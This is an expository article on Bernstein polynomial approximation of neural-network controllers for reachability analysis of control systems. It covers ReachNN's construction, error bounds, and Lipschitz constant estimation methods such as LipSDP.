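# Bernstein polynomial approximation of neural-network controllers and its error bounds

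## What has to be proved about a neural network that controls a physical system

Bernstein polynomial approximation is a technique for proving that a physical system controlled by a neural network behaves safely. A neural-network controller is a trained feed-forward network that reads the system's state (such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead) and outputs a control input, such as an acceleration. The network's formula is too long and irregular to analyse directly, so verification tools replace it with a polynomial on a bounded set of inputs and compute a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two. A Bernstein polynomial is built from a function's values on a regular grid, weighted by binomial probabilities, so constructing one requires only the network's outputs at the grid points. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *ReachNN* for almost any kind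 of network.

### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which changes according to a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where u is the control input. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, the network reads the current state and computes u = κ(x), where κ is the function the network represents. The control input then stays constant until the next reading, while the state keeps changing. The time δ between readings is the control step.

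Huang and colleagues require f to be Lipschitz continuous in the state. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Such a function cannot jump or become arbitrarily steep. This requirement ensures that each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory, so the only uncertainty is where the system starts.

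Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Three activation functions matter here. ReLU, max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph has a kink at zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth curve that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1. Their Lipschitz constants are 1, 1/4 and 1, respectively, so a network that uses them also has a Lipschitz constant.

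A typical test problem comes from the yearly friendly competition among verification tools, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). A car with a neural cruise controller follows another car, which suddenly brakes. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. It takes as input the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs a new acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The starting positions and speeds are known only to within intervals. For example, the following car's starting speed is between 30 and 30.2. The task is to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance, which depends on speed, for the next five seconds, or 50 control steps.

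### The question, and why simulation cannot settle it

These problems specify a set X₀ of starting states, a goal set, a set of unsafe states and a time limit. Every trajectory that starts in X₀ must reach the goal set within the time limit and must not enter the unsafe set before that limit. Some problems, such as the cruise controller, require only that trajectories avoid the unsafe set.

Simulating the system from a finite number of starting states cannot give a formal guarantee, because X₀ contains infinitely many states. With four state variables, testing 100 values of each takes 100 million runs and still leaves the states between the grid points untested. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry widely uses simulation because it can handle large systems.

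Simulation is better at finding failures, since a single bad trajectory refutes a claim about all of them. But a numerical solver only approximates the solution of the differential equation, so an apparent failure still has to be checked. CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with rigorous sets before reporting a violation, because "simulations are not sound". Neither simulation nor proof settled one of the competition's problems, a spacecraft docking with a 40-second limit. CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew very rapidly over time, and Sasaki and colleagues list the result as unknown.

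A proof has to cover every starting state, so it works with the reachable set, meaning all states that the controlled system can enter from X₀. Reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear systems, even without a network, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Tools therefore compute a superset of the reachable set. If the superset contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set. If the whole superset lies inside the goal at some moment, every true trajectory is in the goal at that moment.

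An analysis is sound if it never leaves out a possible behaviour, and only a sound analysis can support a proof of safety. If the superset touches the unsafe set, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may come from overestimation in the computation rather than from a real trajectory. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore labels this outcome inconclusive rather than unsafe. Its test for reaching the goal is also stricter than the property itself. The property allows each starting state to arrive at a different time, but the test requires the whole superset to be inside the goal at one moment, so a controller can satisfy the property and still fail the test.

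### Building the superset one control step at a time

Even one step of the loop is hard to enclose exactly when it includes a network. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compute a box (a set in which each variable ranges over its own interval) that is guaranteed to contain every possible next state, then repeat the calculation from that box. ReachNN follows the same scheme in continuous time, where the state also has to be enclosed between readings. It does this with flowpipes, which are sets that each contain every state reachable during a short stretch of time. Starting from X₀, the algorithm repeats the following steps for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

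1. Compute a set Uᵢ that contains the network's output κ(x) for every state x in Xᵢ.
2. Divide the control step into short stretches. For each stretch, compute a flowpipe that contains every state the plant can pass through if it starts the control step in Xᵢ and receives a constant control input from Uᵢ.
3. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the end of the control step. The result is Xᵢ₊₁, a superset of the states in which the next reading can find the plant.
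4. Add the flowpipes to the collection and go back to the first step with Xᵢ₊₁.

After N control steps with k flowpipes each, the tool has computed N·k flowpipes. Their union contains every state reachable up to time Nδ, but the analysis does not cover later times.

The second step was largely solved by 2019. Programs such as Flow\*, which Huang and colleagues used, already produced flowpipes for nonlinear differential equations. The difficulty was in the first step, choosing Uᵢ. Any slack in Uᵢ enlarges the flowpipes and therefore Xᵢ₊₁, which enlarges the set of outputs to enclose next time.

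### What an interval leaves out

The simplest choice for Uᵢ is the interval from the smallest to the largest output the network can produce on Xᵢ. This choice is correct, but it often makes the analysis useless. To see why, let the plant be x′ = u, the controller u = −x, and the control step 0.2, with x starting anywhere between −1 and 1. Each control step moves x to x + 0.2u = 0.8x, so after ten steps x lies within 0.11 of zero.

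Replacing the controller by its output interval, [−1, 1], discards the fact that x = 1 produces u = −1. The calculation must then allow x = 1 together with u = 1, so the superset grows to [−1.2, 1.2] after one step and to about [−6.2, 6.2] after ten, even though the actual controller stabilizes the plant. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe this error as treating the controller as an adversary, since it pairs every state with the worst input that any state could have produced.

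Enclosing the output as a function of the state solves this problem. A Taylor model does so with a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder. It encloses a function g on a box if g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. Suppose a network approximates u = −x to within 0.01. Its Taylor model is −x + [−0.01, 0.01], and one control step gives 0.8x + [−0.002, 0.002]. The −x cancels part of the x, as it does in the real loop. After ten steps, the superset lies within 0.12 of zero, compared with a true figure of about 0.11.

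The polynomial in a Taylor model can be any polynomial approximation, not only a Taylor expansion, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express*. This matters for ReLU networks, which have no derivative at their kinks and so can't always be Taylor-expanded. Flow\* also represents its flowpipes as Taylor models, with polynomials in the starting state. Substituting such a flowpipe into the controller's polynomial gives the control input as a polynomial in the starting state too, which preserves the link between state and input from one control step to the next. Only the remainders go through plain interval arithmetic, so overestimation still builds up in them.

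How much the polynomial part saves on a real network is visible in a calculation by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. Their plant is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight, with four state variables. On a box with sides of 0.1 they fitted a polynomial to the controller by regression. Its main terms are

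0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

and its quadratic terms are tiny. The difference from the network never exceeds 0.0178. Across the box the linear terms alone vary by 0.1 × (1.01 + 0.54 + 0.69 + 2.1), or about 0.43. Any interval that contains all the network's outputs must therefore be about 0.4 wide, while the Taylor model's remainder is 0.036 wide. Roughly nine-tenths of what an interval would count as uncertainty is ordinary, predictable response to the state.

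With the same plant and a smaller starting box, 0.01 on each side, the interval method stopped giving useful results after two control steps, while the polynomial method continued past twenty. However, Dutta and colleagues had designed their error calculation for ReLU networks. Verisig, another tool of the time, handled sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU. Neither tool could handle a controller that mixed ReLU with sigmoid or tanh.

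Huang and colleagues chose such a controller for their demonstration. The plant has two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁.

The network has two hidden layers of twenty neurons and uses both ReLU and tanh. The control step is 0.2. The system starts with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6, and the proof must show that it reaches the region where x₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 0.05 and 0.3. Simulations from 100 random starting states showed no problems. But when the network's output was represented by an interval, the flowpipes grew so large that they exceeded the solver's tolerance within 25 control steps. With a Bernstein polynomial and an error interval with a half-width of about 0.015, the flowpipes stayed close to the simulated trajectories and ended inside the goal. Both runs used the same plant, network and flowpipe program, so the different results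 came from how the controller's output was represented.

The comparison somewhat overstates the polynomial's advantage, because plain intervals are the weakest alternative. A tool can narrow every output interval by cutting the starting set into small boxes and treating each separately, though each additional state variable multiplies the number of boxes. Later tools also bound the network's output by linear functions of its input, which preserves most of the dependence between them with little computation. The example still shows that an analysis has to keep this dependence in some form.

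### The condition that the polynomial must meet

For the polynomial to stand in for the network, one condition has to hold in every control step. Let B be a box that contains Xᵢ, let P be the polynomial and let ε be the error bound. Then

|κ(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε for every x in B.

For every x in B, the network's output lies between P(x) − ε and P(x) + ε, so the pair (P, [−ε, ε]) is a Taylor model of the network on B. If the controller has several outputs, each needs its own polynomial and bound. The method remains sound when the box B is larger than Xᵢ, because a bound that holds on all of B also holds on Xᵢ. B, P and ε change from one control step to the next.

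To prove that this condition suffices, suppose that a true trajectory's state x lies in Xᵢ at the start of a control step. By the condition, the difference e = κ(x) − P(x) lies between −ε and ε, so the network's output κ(x) = P(x) + e is one of the control inputs that the analysis allows for that state. The flowpipes contain the plant's motion under every allowed input, so they contain its real motion. At the end of the control step the trajectory is in Xᵢ₊₁, and the same argument applies again. Since every trajectory begins in X₀, none can leave the flowpipes. Huang and colleagues state the result as a theorem with two premises, that the flowpipes enclose the solutions of the differential equation and that the Taylor model encloses the network in every control step. The argument holds regardless of how P was found or which activation functions the network contains.

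The proof is sound only if the network's output stays within ε of P at every state in Xᵢ. If the output leaves this band at even one state, the trajectory through that state may escape from the flowpipes, and a verdict of "safe" proves nothing. A bound far above the true error is as sound as a tight one. For example, taking P to be the midpoint of the output interval and ε to be half the interval's width meets the condition, but this is the interval method again, with all its faults. The bound has to be tight for the proof to have a chance of succeeding.

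Because the network is a continuous function, a classical theorem guarantees that polynomials can approximate it on a box as closely as one likes. The theorem does not give the error bound ε for a particular network and polynomial. Comparing the two at a million points does not give ε either, because the largest difference may lie between the points. A million simulations fail to prove safety for the same reason. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change between points, and ReachNN uses this limit to derive a bound for the whole box from finitely many evaluations.

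## Building the Bernstein polynomial on a box of inputs

Karl Weierstrass proved the classical theorem on polynomial approximation in 1885. As Heitzinger (2003) points out in *Univariate Bernstein Polynomials*, the usual textbook proofs show that a suitable polynomial exists but not how to find it. Sergei Bernstein gave an explicit formula in 1912, in a two-page paper that proved Weierstrass's theorem using probability. His original proof was more complicated than the version used today, according to *Sergei Natanovich Bernstein (1880-1968)*, a bibliography from History of Approximation Theory.

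### One input

Take a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 and choose a degree d. The Bernstein polynomial of f is

P(x) = Σ f(k/d) · b(k, d, x), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

with the weights

b(k, d, x) = C(d, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The formula uses f only at the d + 1 equally spaced points 0, 1/d, 2/d, …, 1.

Each weight is a binomial probability. If a coin lands heads with probability x, then b(k, d, x) is the chance of exactly k heads in d tosses. The weights are therefore never negative and always add up to 1, and P(x) is the average of f(K/d), where K is the random number of heads. For example, at degree 3 and x = 0.2 the weights are 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008, so

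P(0.2) = 0.512 f(0) + 0.384 f(1/3) + 0.096 f(2/3) + 0.008 f(1).

The grid values near x count most, but the distant ones also count a little, so P usually doesn't match the grid values except at the two ends of the interval. For f(x) = x² at degree 2, the grid values are 0, 0.25 and 1, and P(x) = (x + x²)/2. At x = 0.5, P is 0.375 instead of 0.25.

Interpolation, which forces the polynomial through every grid value, would have reproduced x² exactly. But for some smooth functions, an interpolating polynomial swings more widely between equally spaced points as the degree rises. A Bernstein polynomial cannot do this, because each of its values is a weighted average of the grid values and so lies between the smallest and largest of them.

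### Several inputs

With n inputs, the interval becomes the unit cube, in which every input ranges from 0 to 1. Each input has its own degree, d₁ to dₙ. Huang and colleagues use the definition

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ f(k₁/d₁, …, kₙ/dₙ) · b(k₁, d₁, x₁) ⋯ b(kₙ, dₙ, xₙ),

where the sum runs over every combination of whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ with each kⱼ between 0 and dⱼ.

Each input now has its own coin, and the tosses are independent. The weight of a grid point is the probability that the coins together produce it. *On convergence of partial derivatives of multivariate Bernstein polynomials* (2015) uses this interpretation to prove convergence from the law of large numbers. Heitzinger (2003), in *Multivariate Bernstein Polynomials*, derives the same formula by approximating in one variable at a time, first in x₁ with the other inputs fixed, then in x₂, and so on.

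Mathematicians have extended Bernstein's formula to several variables in other ways. *On Multivariate Bernstein Polynomials* (Foupouagnigni and Mouafo Wouodjié, 2020) lists five definitions, some of which apply to triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The product form suits controllers because it works on boxes and allows a different degree for each state variable.

The smallest case with two inputs has degree 1 in both and uses only the four corner values. Acu and Gonska (2024), in *Overiteration of d-variate tensor product Bernstein operators*, write it out as

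P(x₁, x₂) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] x₁ + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)] x₂ + [f(0,0) + f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1)] x₁x₂.

The coefficient of x₁x₂ measures how much the effect of one input depends on the other. It is zero if the two effects simply add up.

### From a general box to the unit cube and back

The states of a real plant do not range from 0 to 1. Let B be a box in which each xⱼ runs from lⱼ to uⱼ. Huang and colleagues first rescale every input:

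x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − lⱼ) / (uⱼ − lⱼ).

In the new variables the network is a function κ′ on the unit cube, with κ′(x′) = κ(x). They build the Bernstein polynomial of κ′ and then substitute the expression for x′ⱼ, which turns it into a polynomial in the original variables. In those variables, the grid points have the coordinates

xⱼ = lⱼ + (kⱼ/dⱼ)(uⱼ − lⱼ).

The demonstration controller's starting box runs from 0.8 to 0.9 in x₁ and from 0.5 to 0.6 in x₂, and the polynomial has degree 3 in each input. The grid has 16 points, which combine the x₁ values 0.8, 0.833, 0.867 and 0.9 with the x₂ values 0.5, 0.533, 0.567 and 0.6. The rescaled variables are x′₁ = 10(x₁ − 0.8) and x′₂ = 10(x₂ − 0.5). If an input has a single fixed value, rescaling it would divide by zero, but a constant input needs no variable in the polynomial.

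Usually only the first control step starts from a box. After that, the set Xᵢ of possible states is the end of a flowpipe, which the plant's motion has tilted and bent. Huang and colleagues enclose Xᵢ in a box and build the polynomial there. This is still sound, but the box can be much larger than Xᵢ. For example, if x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ is always within 0.01 of x₁, the states form a thin diagonal strip, and the smallest box around it has about fifty times its area. The error bound has to cover the whole box, including corners the system never visits.

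The loss affects only the error bound and the choice of polynomial, because ReachNN still substitutes the flowpipe itself, not the box, into P.

### The procedure

At the start of each control step, the construction runs as follows.

1. Choose a box B that contains Xᵢ.
2. Choose the degrees d₁, …, dₙ.
3. Evaluate the network at all (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1)⋯(dₙ + 1) grid points of B.
4. Multiply each value by its weight, add up the products, and substitute the original variables for the rescaled ones.

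Flow\*, the program that computes the flowpipes, needs the result in ordinary powers of the variables. Foupouagnigni and Mouafo Wouodjié derive the conversion from repeated differences of the grid values. For one input at degree 2, with grid values a, b and c, it gives

P(x) = a + 2(b − a)x + (a − 2b + c)x².

With several inputs, one takes the differences along each input in turn. *ReachNN\** (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a faster version of the tool, implements the whole construction in a Python module. The module takes a network, a box and a limit on the degrees, and returns a list of exponents and coefficients.

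The coefficients are calculated directly from the network's values, without the regression that Dutta and colleagues needed to find their polynomial. The construction does not use the network's internal structure, so it is the same for any depth and any mixture of activation functions. The weights are needed only later, for the Lipschitz constant in the error bound.

For a controller with several outputs, Huang and colleagues suggest building one polynomial per output. This needs no extra evaluations of the network, because each one returns all the outputs.

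ReachNN must rebuild the polynomial at every control step. For the demonstration controller, 35 control steps with 16 grid points each require 560 network evaluations. A computer finishes these almost instantly, but the full analysis took 589 seconds. Huang and colleagues attribute their long running times mainly to the many additional evaluations needed for the error bound.

### What the polynomial preserves

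A Bernstein polynomial equals the function it approximates at every corner of the box. At x = 0 the coin never lands heads, so all the weight falls on f(0). At x = 1 it always lands heads, so all the weight falls on f(1). The same reasoning applies to all 2ⁿ corners of a box with n inputs.

It also reproduces affine functions (a constant plus multiples of the inputs) at any degree of 1 or more. The coin lands heads d·x times on average in d tosses, so the average of K/d is x. If f(x) = a + cx, the average of f(K/d) is therefore a + cx.

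This matters for ReLU networks, which consist of affine pieces joined at kinks. If no neuron switches between zero and positive anywhere in the box, the network is affine there and the polynomial equals it. Huang and colleagues sampled the difference between network and polynomial at many points in a box with sides of 0.2, for three controllers of the same plant. The error was on the order of 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks and 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network. They left the reason for further study. The ReLU error is probably just rounding, which would mean that the network has no kink in that box.

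For a continuous function that is not affine, the error shrinks to zero as the degree grows, because the proportion of heads settles near x when the number of tosses is large. Foupouagnigni and Mouafo Wouodjié use the standard estimate that grid points at least δ from x have a total weight of at most 1/(4dδ²). At high degree, almost all the weight is therefore close to x, where a continuous function differs little from f(x). The estimate is the same for every x, so the largest error on the interval goes to zero.

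With several inputs, every degree has to grow to guarantee convergence. *Adaptive Bernstein Copulas and Risk Management* (2020) states this condition as the smallest degree going to infinity. For instance, if d₁ stays at 1, the Bernstein polynomial of x₁² is x₁, however high the other degrees are.

The estimate is too loose to be useful at the degrees that ReachNN uses. For degree 3 and δ = 0.2, it bounds the distant weight by 2.08, but that weight cannot exceed 1 because all the weights sum to 1. When a degree-3 polynomial is accurate, it is because the box is small and the network is nearly affine on it.

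Foupouagnigni and Mouafo Wouodjié prove that if a function never decreases as one input grows, its Bernstein polynomial never decreases either. So if a controller brakes harder whenever the gap narrows, the braking command from its polynomial never decreases as the gap narrows. Where the function has continuous derivatives, the polynomials' derivatives converge to them. This matters in a feedback loop because the controller's slope determines how strongly it corrects a deviation.

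### The cost of degree and dimension

The polynomial can have as many terms as the grid has points, (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1)⋯(dₙ + 1). At degree 3 in each input, that is 4⁴ = 256 terms for four inputs and 4¹², or about 16.8 million, for twelve. Lowering the degree to 1 still leaves 2¹² = 4,096 terms for twelve inputs. A polynomial in twelve variables has only 455 coefficients if the exponents in each term add up to at most 3. The Bernstein polynomial can have far more because it limits each exponent separately, which allows terms such as x₁³x₂³⋯x₁₂³.

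Evaluating a small network 16.8 million times is feasible. Working with the resulting polynomial is much harder, because in every control step Flow\* has to substitute a flowpipe for every variable and multiply everything out. Acu and Gonska note that the total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term, can be as high as d₁ + … + dₙ, which is 36 for twelve inputs at degree 3. Flow\* keeps terms only up to a set order, which Huang and colleagues chose between 5 and 12, and moves the rest into the remainder, where they count as uncertainty. A polynomial of higher total degree can therefore lose some of the accuracy its extra terms were meant to provide.

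Huang and colleagues tested six plants with two to four state variables and gave every input of a controller the same degree.

| State variables | Degree for ReLU networks | Degree for all other networks | Most terms | Highest total degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 |

The degree falls as the number of inputs rises, which keeps the total degree at 6 or below. Higher degrees would have improved accuracy little, because the starting boxes had sides between 0.02 and 0.2 and the networks had little room to curve. Degree 1 is exact for a ReLU network with no kink in the box. Where a network does curve, raising the degree reduces the error only gradually. Foupouagnigni and Mouafo Wouodjié quote the mathematician P. J. Davis, who described slow convergence as the trade-off for these polynomials' smoothness.

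Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be too inefficient for controllers with many inputs. Wang and colleagues later addressed this by approximating each activation function separately. An activation function has a single input, so a degree-3 polynomial requires four values per neuron, regardless of the number of state variables.

### A worked example: the maximum of two inputs

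A very small controller is enough to show the method at work. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs the larger one. As a network it has one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, whose outputs it adds:

κ(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Since x₂ is never negative on the unit square, the first neuron outputs x₂. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the second neuron adds x₁ − x₂, and the sum is x₁. Otherwise it adds nothing, and the sum is x₂. The network is affine on each side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and has a kink along it.

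At degree (1, 1) the grid consists of the four corners. The network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at each of the other three, so

P(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

To find the largest error, suppose first that x₁ ≥ x₂. The network then outputs x₁, and the difference is

P − κ = x₂ − x₁x₂ = x₂(1 − x₁).

For a given x₁, this difference is largest when x₂ = x₁, the largest value the assumption allows. It then equals x₁(1 − x₁), which is greatest at x₁ = 0.5. Exchanging the two inputs gives the same result for x₂ ≥ x₁. The largest error on the square is therefore 0.25, at the centre, where the polynomial gives 0.75 and the network gives 0.5.

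P is never below the network, because the maximum is a convex function and averaging a convex function over the grid can only raise it. Lowering P by 0.125 would therefore halve the largest error. ReachNN doesn't make this adjustment and uses an error interval that extends equally far above and below P.

Raising the degree reduces the error slowly. At degree (3, 3), the polynomial has up to 16 terms and a largest error of 0.156. At degree (10, 10), it has up to 121 terms and a largest error of 0.088. Using a smaller box works better. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the kink still crosses the box from corner to corner, but the four-term polynomial's largest error shrinks to a fifth of its size, to 0.05. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, the kink is outside the box, and the polynomial is x₁, with no error.

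## Computing a Lipschitz constant for the network

A few lines of algebra gave the largest error for the maximum of two inputs. A controller with dozens of neurons is too complicated for that, so Huang and colleagues derive error bounds from a Lipschitz constant L of the network. Their a priori bound is proportional to L and can be computed without comparing the network with the polynomial. Their sampling bound is the largest difference found on a grid of points, plus L times the diagonal of a grid cell to allow for larger differences between the points. The same L limits how fast both the network and the polynomial can change.

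Both bounds are valid only if L is at least the smallest Lipschitz constant that holds on the box. A larger L keeps them valid but requires more sample points, because the grid spacing must shrink as L grows to keep the allowance the same size. With n inputs, the number of sample points grows like Lⁿ, so for a controller with four inputs, a constant ten times too high requires 10,000 times as many.

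### Why sampled slopes are not enough

A simple estimate is to evaluate the network at many points and take the steepest slope between neighbours. That slope can never exceed the true constant, so the estimate errs in the unsafe direction. Three ReLU neurons are enough to show how badly:

f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.52) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.55) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.58).

The network's output is zero except between 0.52 and 0.58, where it rises linearly to 0.3 at x = 0.55 and falls linearly back to zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 10. The output is zero at all eleven sample points 0, 0.1, …, 1, so every sampled slope is zero, and so is the degree-10 Bernstein polynomial built from those points. An error bound based on these samples would also be zero, although the network and the polynomial differ by 0.3 at x = 0.55.

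DeepNNC, the tool Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) present in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, estimates a Lipschitz constant for the whole control loop by multiplying the steepest sampled slope by a safety factor greater than 1. They show that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, as the sample points become dense. But a real analysis uses finitely many points, and in the example above the steepest sampled slope is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. DeepNNC was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN\* in their tests, but their soundness proof assumes that the constant is valid, which can only be guaranteed by computing it from the network's weights.

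### Multiplying the norms of the layers

If one layer stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L₁, and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch it by at most L₁L₂. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore gives a Lipschitz constant for the network.

A layer's weight matrix W multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value when distances are Euclidean. The biases cancel in the difference between the two outputs. Multiplying ‖W‖ by the activation function's Lipschitz constant gives a Lipschitz constant for the layer, which is ¼‖W‖ for sigmoid and ‖W‖ for tanh or ReLU.

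In the network for max(x₁, x₂), the hidden layer's matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer's matrix is (1, 1). Their norms are 1.618 and 1.414, so the product is 2.29. The true constant on the unit square is 1, because the output always equals one of the inputs.

The factors 1/4 and 1 are the steepest slopes of the activation functions anywhere. On a small box, many neurons never reach them. Huang and colleagues therefore compute the range of each neuron's input before choosing a factor:

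1. Start with L = 1 and the box of network inputs.
2. Compute an interval that contains each neuron's input in the next layer, before activation.
3. For sigmoid or tanh, find the largest slope the activation function has on any of these intervals, and multiply it by ‖W‖. For ReLU, delete the rows of W whose neurons never receive a positive input, and take the norm of what remains.
4. Multiply L by the result.
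5. Apply the activation function to the intervals and return to step 2 until no layers are left.

The sigmoid S has slope S(z)(1 − S(z)), which is largest at zero, where it equals 0.25, and falls on either side. For a neuron whose input lies in [2, 3], the slope is largest at 2, where it is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. The reduction is greater for tanh, whose slope is at most 0.071 on the same interval, compared with 1 at zero. If the interval contains zero, the maximum slope is still 0.25 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh.

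For the max network on the box [0, 0.3] × [0.5, 0.8], x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the second neuron is always off. Only the row (0, 1) remains, with norm 1, and the product falls to 1.41. The rest of the excess comes from the output layer's weight for the neuron that is off, and deleting this weight too would give exactly 1.

The refinement also uses a single factor for each sigmoid or tanh layer, so one neuron whose interval contains zero cancels the benefit from nineteen flat ones. Multiplying each row of W by its own neuron's largest slope before taking the norm would also give a valid bound, and never a looser one. Neither change helps the max network on the full unit square, where each neuron is active for some inputs and the product stays at 2.29.

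### Why products grow loose with depth

Each matrix reaches its norm only for differences in one direction. The hidden layer of the max network stretches a difference most when x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1.618. If both neurons are on, the first neuron's output then falls by 1.618 and the second's rises by 2.618. The output layer adds them, so its output rises by only 1. It responds most strongly when both neurons' outputs rise by the same amount. Multiplying the norms assumes that a single change is the worst case for both layers.

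Every extra layer adds another mismatch, and the factors multiply. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested random ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer and found that the product was 6 times a tighter guaranteed bound at five layers and more than 11,000 times at 25. Controllers are usually shallower, but Huang and colleagues still obtained a constant of 874.5 for a five-layer ReLU network that balances a pendulum on a cart. They then retrained the network to lower the constant.

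Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Tighter upper bounds have to account for how the layers interact.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the tightest practical bounds in the Euclidean norm, or 2-norm. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the least conservative method with a polynomial-time guarantee. LipSDP relies on the activation function's average slope between any two points staying within fixed limits α and β, a property that the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls slope restriction. For ReLU the limits are 0 and 1, so sz − s² is never negative when a neuron's input changes by z and its output by s.

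LipSDP attaches a nonnegative multiplier to each neuron's inequality and looks for a combination that proves the smallest possible constant. For the max network, let a and b be the changes in x₁ and x₂, and let s and t be the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. With multipliers 4 and 2, one can check that

2(a² + b²) − (s + t)² = 4(sb − s²) + 2(t(a − b) − t²) + 2(a − t/2)² + 2(b − s + t/2)² + s².

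The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by slope restriction, and the others are squares. The change in the output, s + t, is therefore at most √2 times the length of the change in the input, which proves the constant 1.41. For larger networks, a solver finds the multipliers by solving a semidefinite program, in which a condition on a matrix ensures that the remaining terms form a sum of squares.

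Over the whole plane, no constant below 1.41 is valid. If x₂ is negative and x₁ is larger than x₂, the network outputs x₁ − x₂, which has exactly this slope. On the unit square, however, x₂ is never negative, so the first neuron is always on and s = b. Using this fact gives

a² + b² − (b + t)² = 2(t(a − b) − t²) + (a − t)²,

which proves the exact constant, 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani automate this use of local information for a ball around a chosen input. In each layer, they compute every neuron's input at the centre of the ball, then use a Lipschitz constant for the preceding layers to bound how far that input can move from its central value. The resulting range gives each neuron its own α and β. They then solve a small semidefinite program that involves only two consecutive weight matrices, and pass a summary matrix to the next layer. Computation time grows in proportion to depth. A faster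 variant replaces each semidefinite program with a formula.

The table gives their results for random ReLU networks with five inputs, two outputs and 40 neurons per layer. LipSDP's bounds hold for all inputs, and the local bounds hold on a ball of radius 1. Times on a laptop are in brackets.

| Layers | Product of norms | LipSDP | Local, small programs | Local, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 3.77 (7 s) | 4.57 (7 s) | 7.89 (0.04 s) |
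| 10 | 81.7 | 1.95 (7 s) | 2.07 (14 s) | 7.80 (0.13 s) |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.91 (21 s) | 6.21 (25 s) | 31.8 (0.18 s) |
| 20 | 5,187 | 3.19 (51 s) | 0.17 (32 s) | 42.8 (0.28 s) |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.11 (98 s) | 1.32 (44 s) | 62.4 (0.33 s) |

The local bound is sometimes larger than the global one, probably because the method fixes the multipliers of early layers before it reaches the later ones. Both bounds are valid, so a tool can compute both and keep the smaller.

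For networks with five layers of 20 neurons, about the size of the neural cruise controller, the product was 3.31. LipSDP gave 0.64 in 1.5 seconds, the small programs gave 0.27 in 4.4 seconds, and the formula gave 0.96 in 0.014 seconds. With five inputs, lowering L from 3.31 to 0.27 reduces the number of sample points by a factor of about 260,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the new methods' advantage, because the networks had random rather than trained weights and Xu and Sivaranjani used the plain product as the baseline, without Huang and colleagues' interval refinement.

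The methods also work on much larger networks. For a network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, the product was 8 × 10¹⁴, and the small programs gave 4,764 in 24 minutes. LipSDP could handle networks of this depth only in blocks of ten layers, and multiplying the blocks' constants gave 32,328 in 27 minutes.

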